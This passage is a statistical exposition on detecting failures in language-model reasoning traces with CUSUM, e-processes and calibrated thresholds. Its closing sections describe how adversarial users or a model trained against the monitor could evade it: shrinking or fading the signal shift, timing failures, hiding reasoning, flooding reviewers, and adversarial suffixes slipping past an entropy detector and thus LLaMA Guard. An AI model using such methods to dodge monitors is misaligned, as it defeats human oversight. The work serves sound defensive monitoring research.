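Shiryaev's false-alarm probability averages over an assumed distribution of onset times, under which every trace fails if it runs long enough. Real traces usually end before then, and many never fail. Limiting the probability of an alarm before the onset to 5% is therefore not the same as limiting the share of healthy traces flagged to 5%.

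Moustakides later connected the three criteria by imagining an opponent who chooses the onset to make the delay as long as possible. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee's summary, Lorden's criterion corresponds to an opponent who sees the readings, and Pollak's to one who knows only how the test performs. Under Shiryaev's, the opponent has no choice because the distribution of the onset is fixed. Lorden's worst-case criterion may suit reasoning traces, since a model's mistakes can depend on the reasoning before them. If mistakes tend to follow stretches that look especially healthy, the average delay will be close to the worst case.

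### Scores that are not likelihood ratios

Most monitors don't have the true log-likelihood ratio. They take a probe score or an entropy value and subtract a reference value, so that the result, Y, is negative on average for healthy tokens and positive on average for failing ones. CUSUM works with Y in place of the log-likelihood ratio, but the threshold no longer has the same meaning.

The conversion requires a number ω, defined as the positive solution of

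E₀[e^(ωY)] = 1,

where E₀ is the average over healthy tokens. For independent readings, Itkin shows that the ARL then grows roughly as e^(ωh), while the delay is about h/E₁[Y], where E₁ is the average over failing tokens. Eliminating h gives

delay ≈ ln(ARL)/I, with I = ω × E₁[Y].

I is the *information rate* the score achieves, in nats per token. For the true log-likelihood ratio, ω equals 1 and I equals D. For any other score, I is at most D. Because e^(ωY) averages 1 on healthy tokens, multiplying f₀ by e^(ωY) gives another probability distribution, g. The score would be ideal if failing tokens followed g. The difference D − I equals the divergence of the real failing distribution f₁ from g, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if ωY is the true log-likelihood ratio. *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (Cooper and Meyn, 2024) derives a corresponding expression for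 the lost information that also covers some dependent signals.

The formula shows why rescaling a score cannot shorten the delay at a given ARL. Doubling every value of Y doubles E₁[Y] and halves ω, so I stays the same. The sum climbs twice as fast, but the threshold must also double to keep the ARL unchanged. Temperature scaling, which recalibrates a classifier by dividing its log-odds by a constant, therefore does not change the delay at a given ARL, provided the reference value is divided by the same constant.

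Changing the reference value does affect the delay. Suppose the monitor scores a firing as 1 and a silent step as 0, then subtracts a reference value. A reference value of 0.125, midway between the firing rates of 5% and 20%, gives I = 0.135, close to the D of 0.140. With 0.175, the sum still rises on failing traces, but only by 0.025 per step on average. I falls to 0.062, and the delay for the same ARL more than doubles.

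When Y is roughly normal and the reference value lies midway between the two average scores, Itkin's formula simplifies to I = 2m²/σ², where m is half the gap between those averages and σ is the standard deviation of the score on healthy tokens. To shorten the delay, a designer has to widen the gap relative to σ. Recalibrating an existing score nonlinearly may help a little. For a learned hallucination score, Itkin found that this raised I from 0.78 to 0.87 nats, still far below the estimated 3.5 nats in the underlying features.

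### Putting a price on both errors

The theory so far gives the shortest delay for a chosen ARL but doesn't determine which ARL to choose. That depends on the costs. Let c_f be the cost of a false alarm, c_d the cost of each token of delay, and p the probability per token that a failure begins. If the monitor uses the true log-likelihood ratio, false alarms occur about e^(−h) times per token and each failure costs about h/D tokens of delay. The average cost per token is then

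c_f e^(−h) + p c_d h/D.

Raising h makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives

h = ln[c_f D/(p c_d)].

Itkin measured p, the rate at which hallucinations begin, as 0.004 in RAGTruth, a collection of human-annotated model outputs. If p has this value, D is 0.5 nats, and one false alarm is as bad as 100 tokens of delay, the optimal threshold h is ln 12,500, or about 9.4. The ARL is then about 12,500 tokens and the delay about 19 tokens. At the optimum, the expected loss from delay is h times the expected loss from false alarms, which here is more than nine times.

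If the penalty for a false alarm is ten times larger, equivalent to 1,000 tokens of delay, h rises to 11.7 and the ARL to 125,000, but the delay increases only from 19 to about 23 tokens. A tenfold error in the penalty therefore has little effect on the delay, although it changes the number of false alarms tenfold.

These first-order approximations treat the ARL as exactly e^h, ignoring overshoot, and also ignore traces that end before the alarm. A D of 0.5 corresponds to a normally distributed score whose mean shifts by one standard deviation, a case with a more accurate approximation. At h = 9.4, this approximation still gives a delay of 19 tokens but an ARL of about 80,000, so the threshold is higher than necessary. Repeating the optimisation with it gives h ≈ 7.6, which returns the ARL to about 12,500 and reduces the delay to about 15 tokens. The best ARL is c_f D/(p c_d) in both calculations,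 so it is safer to use the formula to choose the ARL and then find the matching threshold by simulation or on healthy traces.

The calculation also penalizes every false alarm equally, however close it comes to a real onset. Cooper and Meyn object with the example of an engine that makes odd noises an hour before it fails. An alarm during that hour counts as false, though the driver would welcome it. They instead penalize an alarm in proportion to how early it is, with each unit of earliness weighted κ times as heavily as a unit of delay. The best threshold then grows as ln κ + ½ ln ln κ, divided by a constant that depends on the score. In one of their models, the full approximation was accurate from κ = 25 upwards. Their version suits a monitor that resamples, since going back from a point just before a mistake loses very little.

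### From an average run length to a rate per trace

How much protection an ARL of 12,500 tokens gives depends on the length of the traces. With independent readings and a high threshold, the time to the first false alarm follows roughly an exponential distribution, as Xie and colleagues explain. For a healthy trace of m tokens,

false-alarm rate ≈ 1 − e^(−m/ARL).

With an ARL of 12,500, a monitor flags about 8% of healthy traces that run for 1,000 tokens and 55% of those that run for 10,000. To limit the false alarm rate to alpha over m tokens, the monitor needs an ARL of m / −ln(1 − alpha). A 5% rate over 10,000 tokens requires an ARL of about 195,000.

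Unlike the one-sided Wald test, CUSUM has no false-alarm limit that holds for traces of any length, because each reset gives healthy data a new chance to trigger an alarm. On a healthy trace that never ended, a false alarm would be practically certain. In the probe example with h = 4.605, CUSUM's false-alarm rate over 120 steps is about 6%, while the one-sided Wald test with the same threshold stays below 1%.

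The false-alarm rate also has a guaranteed upper limit that does not rely on the exponential approximation. If CUSUM raises an alarm within m tokens, a one-sided Wald test started at one of those tokens must have reached h. On a healthy trace, each of the m possible tests has a chance of at most e^(−h) of doing so, so the false-alarm rate is at most m × e^(−h). Setting h = ln(m/alpha) keeps the rate to at most alpha. For 10,000 tokens and a rate of 5%, h is 12.2. At D = 0.5, the delay is then about 24 tokens, only five more than with an ARL of 12,500, and lowering the rate to 1% raises the delay to about 28. A guarantee per trace therefore adds a moderate delay if the signal is strong, but at D = 0.05 the step from 5% to 1% adds 32 tokens.

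The onset probability in the cost calculation must also match the length of the traces. Itkin's value of 0.004 comes from outputs of about 120 tokens. At that rate, almost no trace of 10,000 tokens would end healthy. If 30% of such traces fail at some point, the onset probability is about 0.000036 per token. With D and the costs as in the first calculation, the best ARL then rises to about 1.4 million tokens and the delay to 28 tokens. The monitor would flag about 0.7% of healthy traces.

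The exponential conversion can be very inaccurate when healthy traces differ from one another. Suppose that 10% of them come from hard problems, where the first false alarm arrives after 1,000 tokens on average, and that the average for the other 90% is 100,000 tokens. The overall average is 90,100 tokens, which converts to a false-alarm rate of 1.1% for traces of 1,000 tokens. The true rate is about 7%, with most of the false alarms coming from the hard problems. Itkin estimates the ARL by joining healthy outputs into one stream and dividing the number of tokens by the number of alarms. Here that would give an ARL of about 9,200 tokens, which converts to a rate of 10%, which is too high.

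*Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) points out that a large ARL does not ensure a small probability of a false alarm within a given stretch of data, and recommends limiting that probability directly. Tartakovsky's *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems* contains the closest classical counterpart to a false-alarm rate per trace. It limits the largest false-alarm probability over all possible onsets, instead of the average that Shiryaev used. This largest value equals the probability of ever raising an alarm on data without a change.

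### Signals that depend on the past or keep changing

A language model's scores depend on one another, and Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of each score given everything before it. Xie expects that this distribution may keep changing after a failure begins. The proposal concerns a series of completed exchanges between users and a model, but the same description fits the steps within one trace.

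Tze Leung Lai extended CUSUM to this setting in 1998 by conditioning both f₀ and f₁ on the earlier readings and otherwise keeping Page's rule. If the conditional distribution for healthy traces is correct, the ARL is still at least e^h, and the probability of a false alarm in a trace is still at most m × e^(−h). Neither bound requires the readings to be independent.

The delay result needs a condition like the one in Lai's theorem on Wald's test. The average evidence per token after the onset has to settle at a fixed value, wherever the onset falls and whatever came before it. That value replaces D in Lorden's formula. Under this condition, Lai's CUSUM comes as close to the shortest possible delay as the original CUSUM does in the limit of rare false alarms. Alexander Tartakovsky and Venugopal Veeravalli proved a similar result for Shiryaev's rule. Traces of mixed difficulty may break this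 condition too.

Conditioning on the past can also require a lot of computation, because the failing distribution may depend on how long ago the failure began. The monitor then has to keep a separate sum for every possible onset. Lai proposed considering only onsets within a recent window. *Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018) describes this approach as needing less computation while remaining optimal in the limit.

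Ignoring the dependence between scores can make the predicted effect of the threshold on the ARL badly wrong. In Itkin's hallucination detector, the scores of consecutive tokens have a correlation of 0.94. If the scores had been independent, ω would have been 0.95, and raising h by one would have multiplied the ARL by about 2.6. The observed ω was 0.044, so the same increase raised the ARL by less than 5%. The theory for dependent data doesn't predict the delay well in this case either. The formula for independent scores gives 5.9 tokens and the one for dependent scores gives 126, while the measured delay was 11.5 tokens among the failures the detector caught. Itkin attributes the mismatch to the detector raising its alarms before the correlations had time to average out, whereas the theory assumes a much longer wait.

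Detection also slows when the evidence weakens after the onset. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe an extension of the theory of Wald's test to cases where the accumulated evidence does not grow in proportion to time. If it grew as 0.5 times the square root of the number of tokens, it would take about 356 tokens to reach a threshold of 9.4, compared with 19 for steady growth at 0.5 per token. An adversary could deliberately cause such a slowdown by making the shift shrink over time.

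A fault may also disappear completely. In RAGTruth, a hallucinated passage averages about 11 tokens, after which the text returns to normal. Itkin considers this long enough to treat the failing state as steady. That is reasonable if detection takes one or two tokens, but in the calculation above it takes 19, and only about one passage in six lasts that long. In shorter passages, the sum usually starts falling before it reaches the threshold, and the next reset erases the evidence. Xie and colleagues review versions of CUSUM for changes that pass through several temporary phases before reaching a lasting one, but they treat a fault that disappears completely as a different problem, in which the alarm has to come while the fault is still present.

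All of these extensions assume that the designer knows the distribution of each reading given the past. If the designer gets this distribution wrong for healthy traces, even the guarantee that the ARL is at least e^h no longer holds.

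## Guarantees when the signal's distribution is unknown and its steps are dependent

Wald's test and CUSUM both require the distribution of healthy readings, which nobody knows exactly for a real model. A designer may be able to assume less, for example that a probe fires with probability at most 5% at each healthy step, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. *E-processes* turn such an assumption into a false-alarm guarantee. Or the designer can leave the distribution unspecified and set the monitor's threshold using a *calibration set* of past traces with known outcomes.

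### Betting against a healthy trace

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain e-processes as a betting game in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the trace is healthy. Before each step she chooses what the bet pays for each possible reading, using anything she has seen so far. If the trace is healthy, the average payoff per unit staked, given the past, must be at most one unit. She stakes all her money at every step, so the payoffs multiply. She can't expect a profit on a healthy trace, so a large fortune is evidence that the trace is failing.

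The earlier probe fires on 5% of healthy steps and 20% of failing ones. A bet that pays 4 for a firing and 0.842 for a silent step has an average payoff of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1 on a healthy trace. These payoffs are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test. If the probe fires on fewer than 5% of healthy steps, the average payoff drops below 1 and the bet is still allowed. The readings can also depend on one another, as long as the chance of a firing on a healthy trace never exceeds 5% given the past.

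The assumed 20% rate affects only how fast the gambler wins. If the probe fires on just 11% of the steps in a failing trace, her wealth barely grows with these payoffs. Payoffs designed for 11% (2.2 and 0.937) would grow it by 0.029 nats per step, reaching 100 in about 160 steps. If she doesn't know which rate to expect, she can put half her money on each set of payoffs. She then always has at least half the wealth she would have had from the better set alone. Her log-wealth is therefore at most 0.69 nats lower, which takes 24 extra steps to make up at the 11% rate.

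She can also estimate the firing rate from the trace so far and revise the payoffs before each step. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the raw estimate. If the probe has not fired yet, that estimate is zero, so the bet pays nothing when the probe first fires and leaves her with nothing to bet on later steps. Smoothing the estimate slightly avoids this.

An e-process is any non-negative running score whose expected value is at most one at every stopping time if the trace is healthy. The gambler's wealth is the standard example. When "healthy" covers many possible distributions and no useful bet is fair under all of them, the analyst can bet separately against each distribution and report the lowest wealth, which is also an e-process.

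### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, on a healthy trace, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha. The proof takes a few lines. Let her stop betting when her wealth reaches 1/alpha, or at step N if that comes first. While she is betting, each change in her wealth has an expected value of at most zero given the past, and whether she is still betting depends only on the past. Her expected final wealth is therefore at most one. If she reached 1/alpha, her final wealth is at least 1/alpha, and otherwise it is at least zero. So

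1 ≥ expected final wealth ≥ (1/alpha) × P(wealth reaches 1/alpha by step N).

The probability is therefore at most alpha for every N, and so for a trace of any length. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as an extension of Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single step chosen in advance.

The true false-alarm rate is often well below alpha. de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, calculate the gap by keeping the terms that the proof drops: the overshoot, any expected losses from unfavourable odds, and the money left on traces that never trigger an alarm. When the wealth is an exact likelihood ratio, the money left at step N equals the missed-detection rate at step N. It follows that

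false-alarm rate = power / average wealth at a false alarm.

Suppose the threshold is 100, the monitor catches 60% of failing traces before they end, and the wealth at a false alarm averages 130. The false-alarm rate is 0.60/130, or 0.46%, less than half of the permitted 1%. A designer who knows both the healthy distribution and the maximum trace length can calculate a lower threshold that brings the rate up to 1%, but the guarantee will not cover traces longer than that maximum.

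### Why dependence does no harm to an exact ratio

For dependent readings, the right quantity is the density ratio of the whole prefix, meaning all readings so far:

Mₜ = p_failing(s₁, …, sₜ) / p_healthy(s₁, …, sₜ).

A new reading s multiplies this ratio by p_failing(s | past) / p_healthy(s | past). The multiplier's average over healthy traces is the sum of its possible values, each weighted by p_healthy(s | past). The healthy probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of p_failing(s | past) over all possible readings, which is one. The ratio is therefore the wealth from a series of fair bets, however strongly the steps depend on one another. Sadhuka and colleagues add that no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm on failing traces, so by this measure none accumulates evidence faster.

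A monitor that ignores dependence can lose its guarantee, as in the earlier example of a probe that repeats each reading once. The repeat carries no information, so it should leave the wealth unchanged. If the monitor counts it as new evidence, each pair of readings multiplies the wealth by 16 when the probe fires and by 0.709 when it is silent. On healthy traces, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.709, or 1.47. Expected wealth therefore grows by 47% every two steps on a healthy trace, and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

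### Bets on a failure that begins partway

A single gambler who has lost money over a long healthy stretch needs time to recover when a failure begins. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by adding a new gambler with one unit at every step. On a healthy trace each gambler's expected wealth is at most one, so their expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps. A process with this property is an *e-detector*. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/alpha, the average run length is at least 1/alpha. As with Ville's inequality, this guarantee requires fair odds but not independence.

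When all the gamblers use the same bets, the monitor can update the total with one line:

Mₜ = Lₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1),

where Lₜ is the payoff at step t. Tracking only the richest gambler, with max(Mₜ₋₁, 1) in place of Mₜ₋₁ + 1, gives CUSUM. On the earlier trace that turned bad at step 31, the total passes 100 at step 43, while CUSUM takes until step 48. The sum isn't simply better, though. With this probe and threshold, its average run length is between 100 and 404 steps, while CUSUM's is about 1,820, so the faster alarm comes with many more false ones.

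To limit false alarms per trace instead, Shin and colleagues give the gamblers smaller starting stakes that add up to at most one. The total is then an ordinary e-process, so Ville's inequality applies, but a gambler who starts late with a small stake takes longer to reach the alarm threshold. If the gambler who begins at step j receives 1/(j(j + 1)), the one who begins at step 300 needs an extra 11.4 nats of evidence, which takes about 82 more steps with this probe. If the designer knows that no trace exceeds 1,000 steps, equal stakes of 1/1,000 reduce the extra delay to about 49 steps.

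### What an estimated ratio loses

An error in the healthy distribution breaks the false-alarm guarantee, whereas an error in the failing distribution only makes the monitor slower to detect failures. Suppose the designer believes the probe fires on 5% of healthy steps, but it actually fires on 6%. The bet's average payoff is then 0.06 × 4 + 0.94 × 0.842, or about 1.03, so the gambler has a small advantage at every step. If the steps are independent, the number ω from the discussion of CUSUM falls from 1 to 0.79. At a threshold of 100, the limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 100^(−0.79), or about 2.6%. If the true firing rate is 8%, the limit is about 13%.

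de la Peña and colleagues also extend Ville's inequality to wealth that drifts upwards on healthy traces. The limit becomes (1 + A) × alpha, where A is the expected total of the upward drift before the alarm or the end of the trace. This bound allows for dependence, but a designer who could calculate A would already know how wrong the healthy distribution was.

A ratio learned from data contains errors in both distributions, so using 1/alpha as its threshold is a heuristic. The false-alarm violations that Sadhuka and colleagues observed are therefore to be expected. Schirmer and colleagues also saw a violation on their Mistral traces, at target rates of 5% and 10%.

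### E-valuator: learn the ratio, then calibrate the threshold

E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, estimates the ratio from one part of the calibration set and chooses the threshold from the rest. By Bayes' rule,

Mₜ = [P(failing | s₁, …, sₜ) / P(healthy | s₁, …, sₜ)] × [P(healthy) / P(failing)].

The designer therefore does not need to model the distribution of the scores. For each step t, a classifier (a logistic regression in the experiments) takes the first t scores and estimates the probability that the trace will fail. If 30% of traces fail and the classifier estimates a 60% chance of failure, the odds of failure have risen from 0.43 to 1.5, so the estimated likelihood ratio is 1.5/0.43, or about 3.5.

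The classifier for step t trains only on traces that lasted at least t steps, while the overall failure rate comes from traces of every length. So if failing traces tend to be longer, reaching step t counts as evidence of failure.

A good estimate of the failure probability doesn't by itself control false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues illustrate this with a verifier that gives 99% of traces a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance, and is right about both groups. Out of 100,000 traces, 495 in the large group and 500 in the small group succeed. Flagging every trace with less than a 1% chance of success therefore flags about half of the successful traces, not 1% of them.

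To set the threshold, e-valuator runs the estimated ratio over n healthy calibration traces it has not trained on and records the ratio's largest value on each. A healthy trace triggers a false alarm exactly when its largest value exceeds the threshold. Each trace contributes a single number, so neither dependence between its steps nor errors in the ratio invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. The calibration traces must be independent draws from the same distribution as the healthy traces the monitor will be used on.

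Sort the n largest values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th of them, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

P(Binomial(n, 1 − alpha) ≥ k) ≤ delta.

The threshold is too low only if it lies below the true cut-off that a fraction alpha of healthy traces exceed. This requires at least k of the n values to lie below the cut-off, and each does so with probability at most 1 − alpha. The rule limits the chance of setting the threshold too low to delta. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most alpha with probability at least 1 − delta over the choice of calibration traces, which statisticians call a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee.

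The highest possible threshold is the largest of the n values. It meets the condition only if (1 − alpha)ⁿ ≤ delta, which means

n ≥ log(delta) / log(1 − alpha).

For delta = 0.05, this requires 299 healthy traces at alpha = 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. With fewer traces, the algorithm returns an infinite threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm. At alpha = 1% with 299 traces, the threshold must be the largest value, so one outlier among the healthy traces can make the monitor almost useless. With 473 traces, the threshold can be the second-largest value.

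Only healthy traces count, so many more traces have to be labelled. The Mistral model that Schirmer and colleagues tested solved 26% of its problems, so collecting 299 healthy traces from it takes about 1,150 attempts. That doubles to 2,300 if half the data is used to train the classifiers, as in Sadhuka and colleagues' experiments.

Averaged over calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is at most alpha + delta, because it is at most alpha with probability 1 − delta and can't exceed one otherwise. To keep that sum to 1%, Sadhuka and colleagues would set alpha to 0.9% and delta to 0.1%, which raises the minimum to 765 healthy traces. This is very cautious, because a new healthy trace exceeds the largest of 299 earlier ones with a probability of at most 1 in 300, so even the simpler setting has an average false-alarm rate of at most about 0.33%.

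### Calibrating a single threshold on the raw score

Schirmer and colleagues skip the ratio and raise an alarm the first time a verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold λ. They choose λ in one of two ways. *Conformal risk control* counts how many of the n healthy calibration traces each candidate λ would have flagged, and takes the largest λ for which

(number flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha.

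The extra one stands for the new trace, in case the monitor flags it. If the new trace and the calibration traces are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information, the new trace is no more likely than any other to be among the lowest-scoring. Its chance of being flagged is therefore at most alpha, averaged over calibration sets.

The other method calculates an *upper confidence bound* on the false-alarm rate at each λ, which is at least as high as the true rate with probability 1 − delta. It then takes the largest λ whose bound is at most alpha. Schirmer and colleagues use the general-purpose Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. With an exact binomial bound, the method would be e-valuator's threshold rule applied to raw scores, so the two methods differ mainly in the quantity they compare with a threshold. Using a fixed threshold on the raw score requires no classifiers or data to train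 them, but it doesn't account for earlier scores or the possibility that even healthy scores change systematically as the trace goes on. Schirmer and colleagues nevertheless found the simple rule competitive.

### On average, with high probability, or without calibration

The calibration methods differ in how much bad luck they allow in the choice of calibration traces. Here is the minimum number of healthy traces for each promise, with delta = 0.05 and an exact binomial bound for the high-probability version:

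| Target false-alarm rate | Holds on average | Holds with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

A guarantee that holds only on average can leave an individual monitor with a false-alarm rate well above the target. With 99 healthy traces and a 1% target, conformal risk control sets the threshold at the lowest score in the calibration set. The true false-alarm rate then has about a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and about a 5% chance of exceeding 3%. An operator who calibrates many monitors may accept this, because their false-alarm rates average out. For a single monitor that will keep the same threshold for months, the high-probability guarantee seems more appropriate, though it reduces power somewhat. With 299 healthy traces and a 1% target, conformal risk control allows two of them to be flagged, while the binomial rule may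 allow none.

An e-process whose odds are fair needs no calibration traces. Ville's inequality applies to every such monitor, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a lucky sample. But the designer has to know something about healthy readings at every step, such as the 5% limit on firings, and the guarantee no longer holds if that assumption is wrong.

### After a shift

The calibration guarantees no longer apply if the prompts or the model change. Xie argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models because users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change and developers update the models. If a change detector signals a shift, Xie suggests that operators may need to suspend the old guarantee and recalibrate.

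Longer traces alone can invalidate a calibrated threshold. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of healthy 50-step traces and false alarms arrive at a constant rate. If a new version of the model writes 200-step traces, the monitor flags 3.9% of the healthy ones. E-valuator may raise even more false alarms if its classifiers have learned to associate length with failure. Ville's inequality bounds the false-alarm probability for traces of any length, but only while the assumption about each step holds, and a new model may well make the probe fire more often.

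Fresh labels can replace the assumption of exchangeability. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies models that keep training while in use, with an automatic verifier that checks every output. The system releases an output if its confidence clears a threshold. For each of 15 candidate thresholds, a gambler bets against the claim that the threshold lets through too many errors. The gambler wins a little when a released output passes the check and loses more when one fails. The system uses the most permissive threshold at which the gambler has won enough. With high probability, the share of errors among released outputs never exceeds the target plus an allowance that shrinks as outputs accumulate. The proof still assumes that looser thresholds let through more errors, and it limits how quickly the set of safe thresholds can drift.

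Approving a threshold is slow when the error target is strict. With a 5% error target and a 5% chance of the guarantee failing, approval takes at least 239 outputs, even if all of them are correct. The method would also need changes before it could monitor reasoning as it happens. Once a monitor stops a trace, nobody learns whether its answer would have been right, so the operator would have to let some flagged traces run to the end.

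### Subgroups and power

A monitor with an overall false-alarm rate of 1% can still have a high rate for some users or problems. If 90% of healthy traces come from easy problems and the monitor flags 0.2% of these traces, it can flag 8.2% of the healthy traces from hard problems and still meet the 1% target. Setting a separate threshold for each group fixes this but requires 299 healthy traces from each. Since only 10% of healthy traces in this example come from hard problems, getting 299 of them means collecting nearly 3,000 healthy traces overall.

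An e-process can cover every group if its bets are fair for all of them. If the probe fires on up to 10% of healthy steps in hard problems, the gambler has to use odds based on 10%. Her wealth then grows by 0.044 nats per step on a failing trace instead of 0.140, so detection takes about three times as long. Xie lists the error rate within a subgroup among the quantities operators could monitor after deployment.

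None of these false-alarm guarantees implies any power to detect failures. Schirmer and colleagues show that the same calibration methods can limit missed detections instead, by using failing calibration traces and choosing the smallest λ that meets the target. With a single threshold, however, once the designer fixes one error rate, the quality of the signal determines the other, which may be very high if the signal is weak.

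A limit on the false-alarm rate also doesn't ensure that most alarms are correct. Suppose 2% of traces fail, and the monitor catches half of them but also flags 5% of healthy traces. In 10,000 traces, it raises 100 correct alarms and 490 false ones. If every alarm aborts a trace, about five out of six aborted traces were healthy.

### A guarantee about the signal is not a guarantee about the answer

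E-valuator and the single-threshold methods define "healthy" by the outcome of the trace, such as a correct final answer. An e-process can also concern only the behaviour of the signal. Lee and colleagues use one to decide when a model's answer has settled, so that the model can stop early. Their preferred signal is the length of the current run of identical trial answers, capped at eight and divided by eight. After smoothing it, they compare it with its own slow moving average and multiply the gambler's wealth at each step by

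1 + λₜ × (signal − moving average),

where the betting fraction λₜ lies between 0 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier steps.

The odds are fair if the signal's expected value, given the past, is at most its moving average. Under that assumption, Ville's inequality limits the chance of an early stop to alpha for any model, without calibration data. Because each step can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, stopping at alpha = 1% takes at least 12 steps.

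But suppose the model quickly settles on a wrong answer and keeps repeating it. The run of identical answers grows, the signal rises above its average, and the gambler wins just as she would with a right answer. The assumption of no upward drift is false for this trace, so alpha doesn't limit the chance of stopping. Setting alpha to 5% therefore doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

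Lee and colleagues report that lowering alpha in their experiments reduced the rate of wrong early stops, but the rate did not match alpha. For applications that need a strict limit on wrong answers, they recommend adding a calibration step based on outcomes. This again requires labelled traces that resemble those the monitor will be used on.

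## What happens to the guarantees when an adversary adapts to the monitor

A designer who estimates the distribution of failing traces from past traces assumes that future failures will look similar, but an adversary who wants to avoid flags will try to make them look different. Ville's inequality and the calibrated thresholds still limit the false-alarm rate as long as healthy traces stay the same, because that rate depends only on healthy traces. Power and detection delay depend on what failing traces look like, so the adversary can affect both.

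### Who the adversary is

The adversary may be a user who crafts inputs to make the model fail without an alarm, and who can try repeatedly. If the monitor misses 5% of failing traces and the attempts are independent, a user who makes the model fail 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one failure past it. A user who wants to overload the reviewers can instead send harmless prompts that look suspicious. This attack breaks the false-alarm guarantee because the resulting traces are healthy but unlike those in the calibration set.

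The adversary may also be a model whose training has rewarded it for not being flagged. The model need not intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever failing behaviour the monitor missed. Training changes healthy traces too, so the operator has to recalibrate, which restores the false-alarm guarantee but not the lost power. Recalibration can reduce power further if some failures are subtle enough to fool the people labelling the traces. With a 1% target and 299 supposedly healthy traces, a single outlier can set e-valuator's threshold. If each of those traces has a 1% chance of being an unnoticed failure, the set has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

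A model that reasons about the monitor can choose when to fail. Lorden's worst-case delay allows for this, unlike Shiryaev's average delay, but neither result helps if the model can also change how its failure appears to the monitor.

### How much a weaker signal costs

If the monitor's readings are normally distributed and a failure raises their average by δ standard deviations, the divergence D is δ²/2, so an adversary who halves the shift cuts the evidence per token to a quarter. At an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 tokens, Lorden's first-order formula gives a delay of about 18 tokens for a shift of 1 standard deviation, 74 for 0.5 and 295 for 0.25. The more accurate approximation for normal readings gives 15, 49 and 153. The delay grows quickly in both cases, even though both assume that the designer knows the new shift and has rebuilt the monitor for it.

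A cleverer stopping rule cannot make up for the lost evidence. Suppose a failing passage lasts n tokens. Even a test that knows exactly where the passage begins and ends, and wrongly flags 1% of healthy passages, can have a power of at most

Φ(δ√n − 2.33),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than a likelihood-ratio test. For 100 tokens, the limit is above 99% at a shift of 0.5, 57% at 0.25 and 9% at 0.1. At a shift of zero it is 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

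An adversary who can shrink the shift over time is even harder to detect. If the shift is 1 at the first failing token, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, the total divergence never exceeds 0.82 nats, however long the trace runs. By the first-order formula, an ARL of 10,000 requires a threshold of roughly 9 nats. Even an ideal test of the whole trace would catch only about 15% of these failures at a 1% false-alarm rate.

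These calculations assume that the adversary can control the signal. In practice, a prompt that has to look ordinary may work less well, and a model that has to hide its reasoning may solve fewer problems. We therefore need experiments to measure how much an adversary can shrink the shift in the signal and still cause the failure.

### CUSUM against adversarial prompts

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) applied CUSUM to attacks by users. In these attacks, the user adds a suffix to a harmful request, and an algorithm has optimised the suffix to make the model comply. The detector runs while the model processes the prompt, before the model generates any reasoning. At each token of the user's message, the detector takes the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. It subtracts the median entropy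 over the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions), divides by a robust estimate of the spread and adds the result to Page's sum, with a reference value of zero.

The benchmark had 1,012 attacks from five families and 1,012 harmless prompts for each of six open-weight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers chose harmless prompts that were about as surprising to the model, on average, as the fluent attacks. They compared detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. Flagging every prompt would have scored 0.67. CUSUM scored 0.77 to 0.85, and the best detector that averaged surprise over short windows scored 0.74 to 0.83. On one Llama model, accumulating the entropy instead of testing each token separately raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82. On that model, 80% of the prompts CUSUM flagged were attacks, and the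 alarms on those attacks all came inside the suffix.

The researchers tuned the threshold for F1, without setting a limit on false alarms. In a separate test with 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, the detector caught 84% of the attacks but also flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. That false alarm rate is far too high for blocking prompts, though it may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, using CUSUM to decide which ones to send to the safety classifier LLaMA Guard cut calls to the classifier by 42%. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82% because the classifier never ran on the attacks that CUSUM let through, so an adversary who gets past CUSUM doesn't need to defeat LLaMA Guard.

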